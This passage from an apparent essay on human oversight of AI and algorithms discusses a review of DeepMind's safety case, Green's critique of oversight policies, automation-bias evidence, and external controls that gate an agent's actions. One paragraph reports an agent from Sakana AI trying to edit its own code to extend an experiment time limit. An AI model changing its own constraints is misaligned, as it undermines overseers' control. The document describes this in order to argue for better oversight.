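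The reviewers found that DeepMind's safety case never defined "severe harm" and did not make clear which systems or which parts of Google it covered. They also challenged its claim about stealth with examples of severe harm that involved no stealth. In 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. This required only access to an important system and a failure of the ordinary controls. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to release the model or had written it purely as research, which an outsider with more access would have known. If it was purely research, their criticisms affect no decision.

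The review shows that outsiders can find gaps in an argument with about four months of one person's work. But companies may not behave differently as a result. Pressure on Boeing's delegated engineers continued even during the expert panel's review, although the FAA could propose fines, which an evaluator working at a company's invitation can't do.

### Does requiring oversight excuse bad machines?

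Some critics think that rules about human oversight do harm. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies from around the world and concluded that people are bad at the oversight they require. Police officers in London judged a face recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule algorithms that advise releasing a defendant, and Green cites evidence that this makes their decisions harsher and sometimes racially biased. Explaining an algorithm's advice can make people trust it more even when it is wrong.

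From this, Green concludes that if a government can answer every doubt about an algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it, it can adopt algorithms it would otherwise have to reject, and blame that person when the algorithms fail. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a mistaken face recognition match, the city's police chief and the system's vendors all blamed the investigators. The chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that if an agency doesn't trust an algorithm without a lot of human correction, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

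Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy*, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, that developers of AI agents give users pause buttons and approval prompts and then treat them as the safety mechanism. But a pause button helps only someone who can tell what the agent has done and when to press it. In the laboratory, an agent could produce a plausible result by a method that no biologist would accept, and experts had to do a good deal of work to discover this. Passi and Singh want organisations that deploy agents to provide time, training and staff for oversight, and to specify who can halt an agent, cancel its passwords or demand that it redo the work. They also want these organisations to insist on access to a vendor's records before anything goes wrong.

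Those recommendations are close to what Article 26(2) requires, so a defender of the Act can reply that it already addresses much of the criticism. An overseer with authority, training and enough time is there to do more than take the blame, and a deployer that fails to support her is breaking the law.

The reply is stronger against Passi and Singh than against Green. Judges have authority, training and a fair amount of time, yet Green's evidence suggests they still make many decisions worse. Support can't fix that if the person has no way of knowing which outputs are wrong. Green wants agencies to test this before they adopt an algorithm, first with lay people and then with the professionals who would use it, and to publish the results for public approval. Neither article of the AI Act requires a deployer to show that its overseers catch errors.

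Green's evidence is also limited because most of it concerns predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and nobody can tell that such a prediction is wrong by looking at the case. By contrast, a radiologist can see a bleed that the machine missed, and a safety driver can see a pedestrian. Green also cites a study in which child welfare staff did override many of an algorithm's errors. His conclusion is strongest for decisions like sentencing and weaker for machines whose mistakes are visible to someone with time to look.

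Removing the machine does not eliminate errors. In an earlier experiment by Skitka's team, an automated aid failed to announce six events. People using the aid missed an average of 2.4 of them, while people without it missed only 0.2. Across all 100 events, though, people with the aid responded correctly 89% of the time, compared with 84% for those without it. Whether to use such an aid depends on how serious it is to miss those six events compared with the others.

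### Needing the overseer less

If overseers are unreliable even with good support, it makes sense to depend on them for less. The most dependable way to do this is to make dangerous actions impossible. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend letting an AI system propose actions while separate software, which the system can't influence, permits or blocks them. Low-risk actions would go ahead automatically, medium-risk ones would need a person's confirmation, and high-risk ones would need independent verification.

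Passi and Singh give an example of why the limit has to be outside the system. In 2024, the company Sakana AI tested an agent that ran scientific experiments under a time limit. When some experiments took too long, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit. An overseer might have spotted this in the logs, but if the agent had been unable to edit the limit, she would not have needed to.

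Safeguards that make errors rarer are usually worth adding, despite the common objection that people get worse at catching errors as errors become rarer. Suppose an overseer catches 84 of 100 dangerous actions and lets 16 through. A new safeguard then blocks 90 of the 100, and because dangerous actions are now rare, her catch rate halves to 42%. About six of the remaining ten get through. Even if she caught none of them, only ten would get through. The drop in her catch rate is still a good reason to keep training overseers.

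A safeguard can fail, of course, and managers may treat it as permission to cut something else.

If the company in the earlier example can't hire three more reviewers, it could instead cut the AI system's output from 400 decisions a day to the 120 that one reviewer can check fully. This would reduce output by 70% and missed errors by about 95%. It addresses production pressure more directly than training does, because it removes the backlog that makes the reviewer hurry.

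Slowing down is also the measure that companies have most reason to resist, and their resistance is reasonable when the work is valuable. If a hospital's software reads fewer scans, some patients wait longer, and a tired doctor may read the rest without help. Slowing down is easier to defend when the extra output mainly benefits the company and the missed errors harm other people. The overseer can't choose to slow down, because she doesn't decide how many items arrive in her queue.
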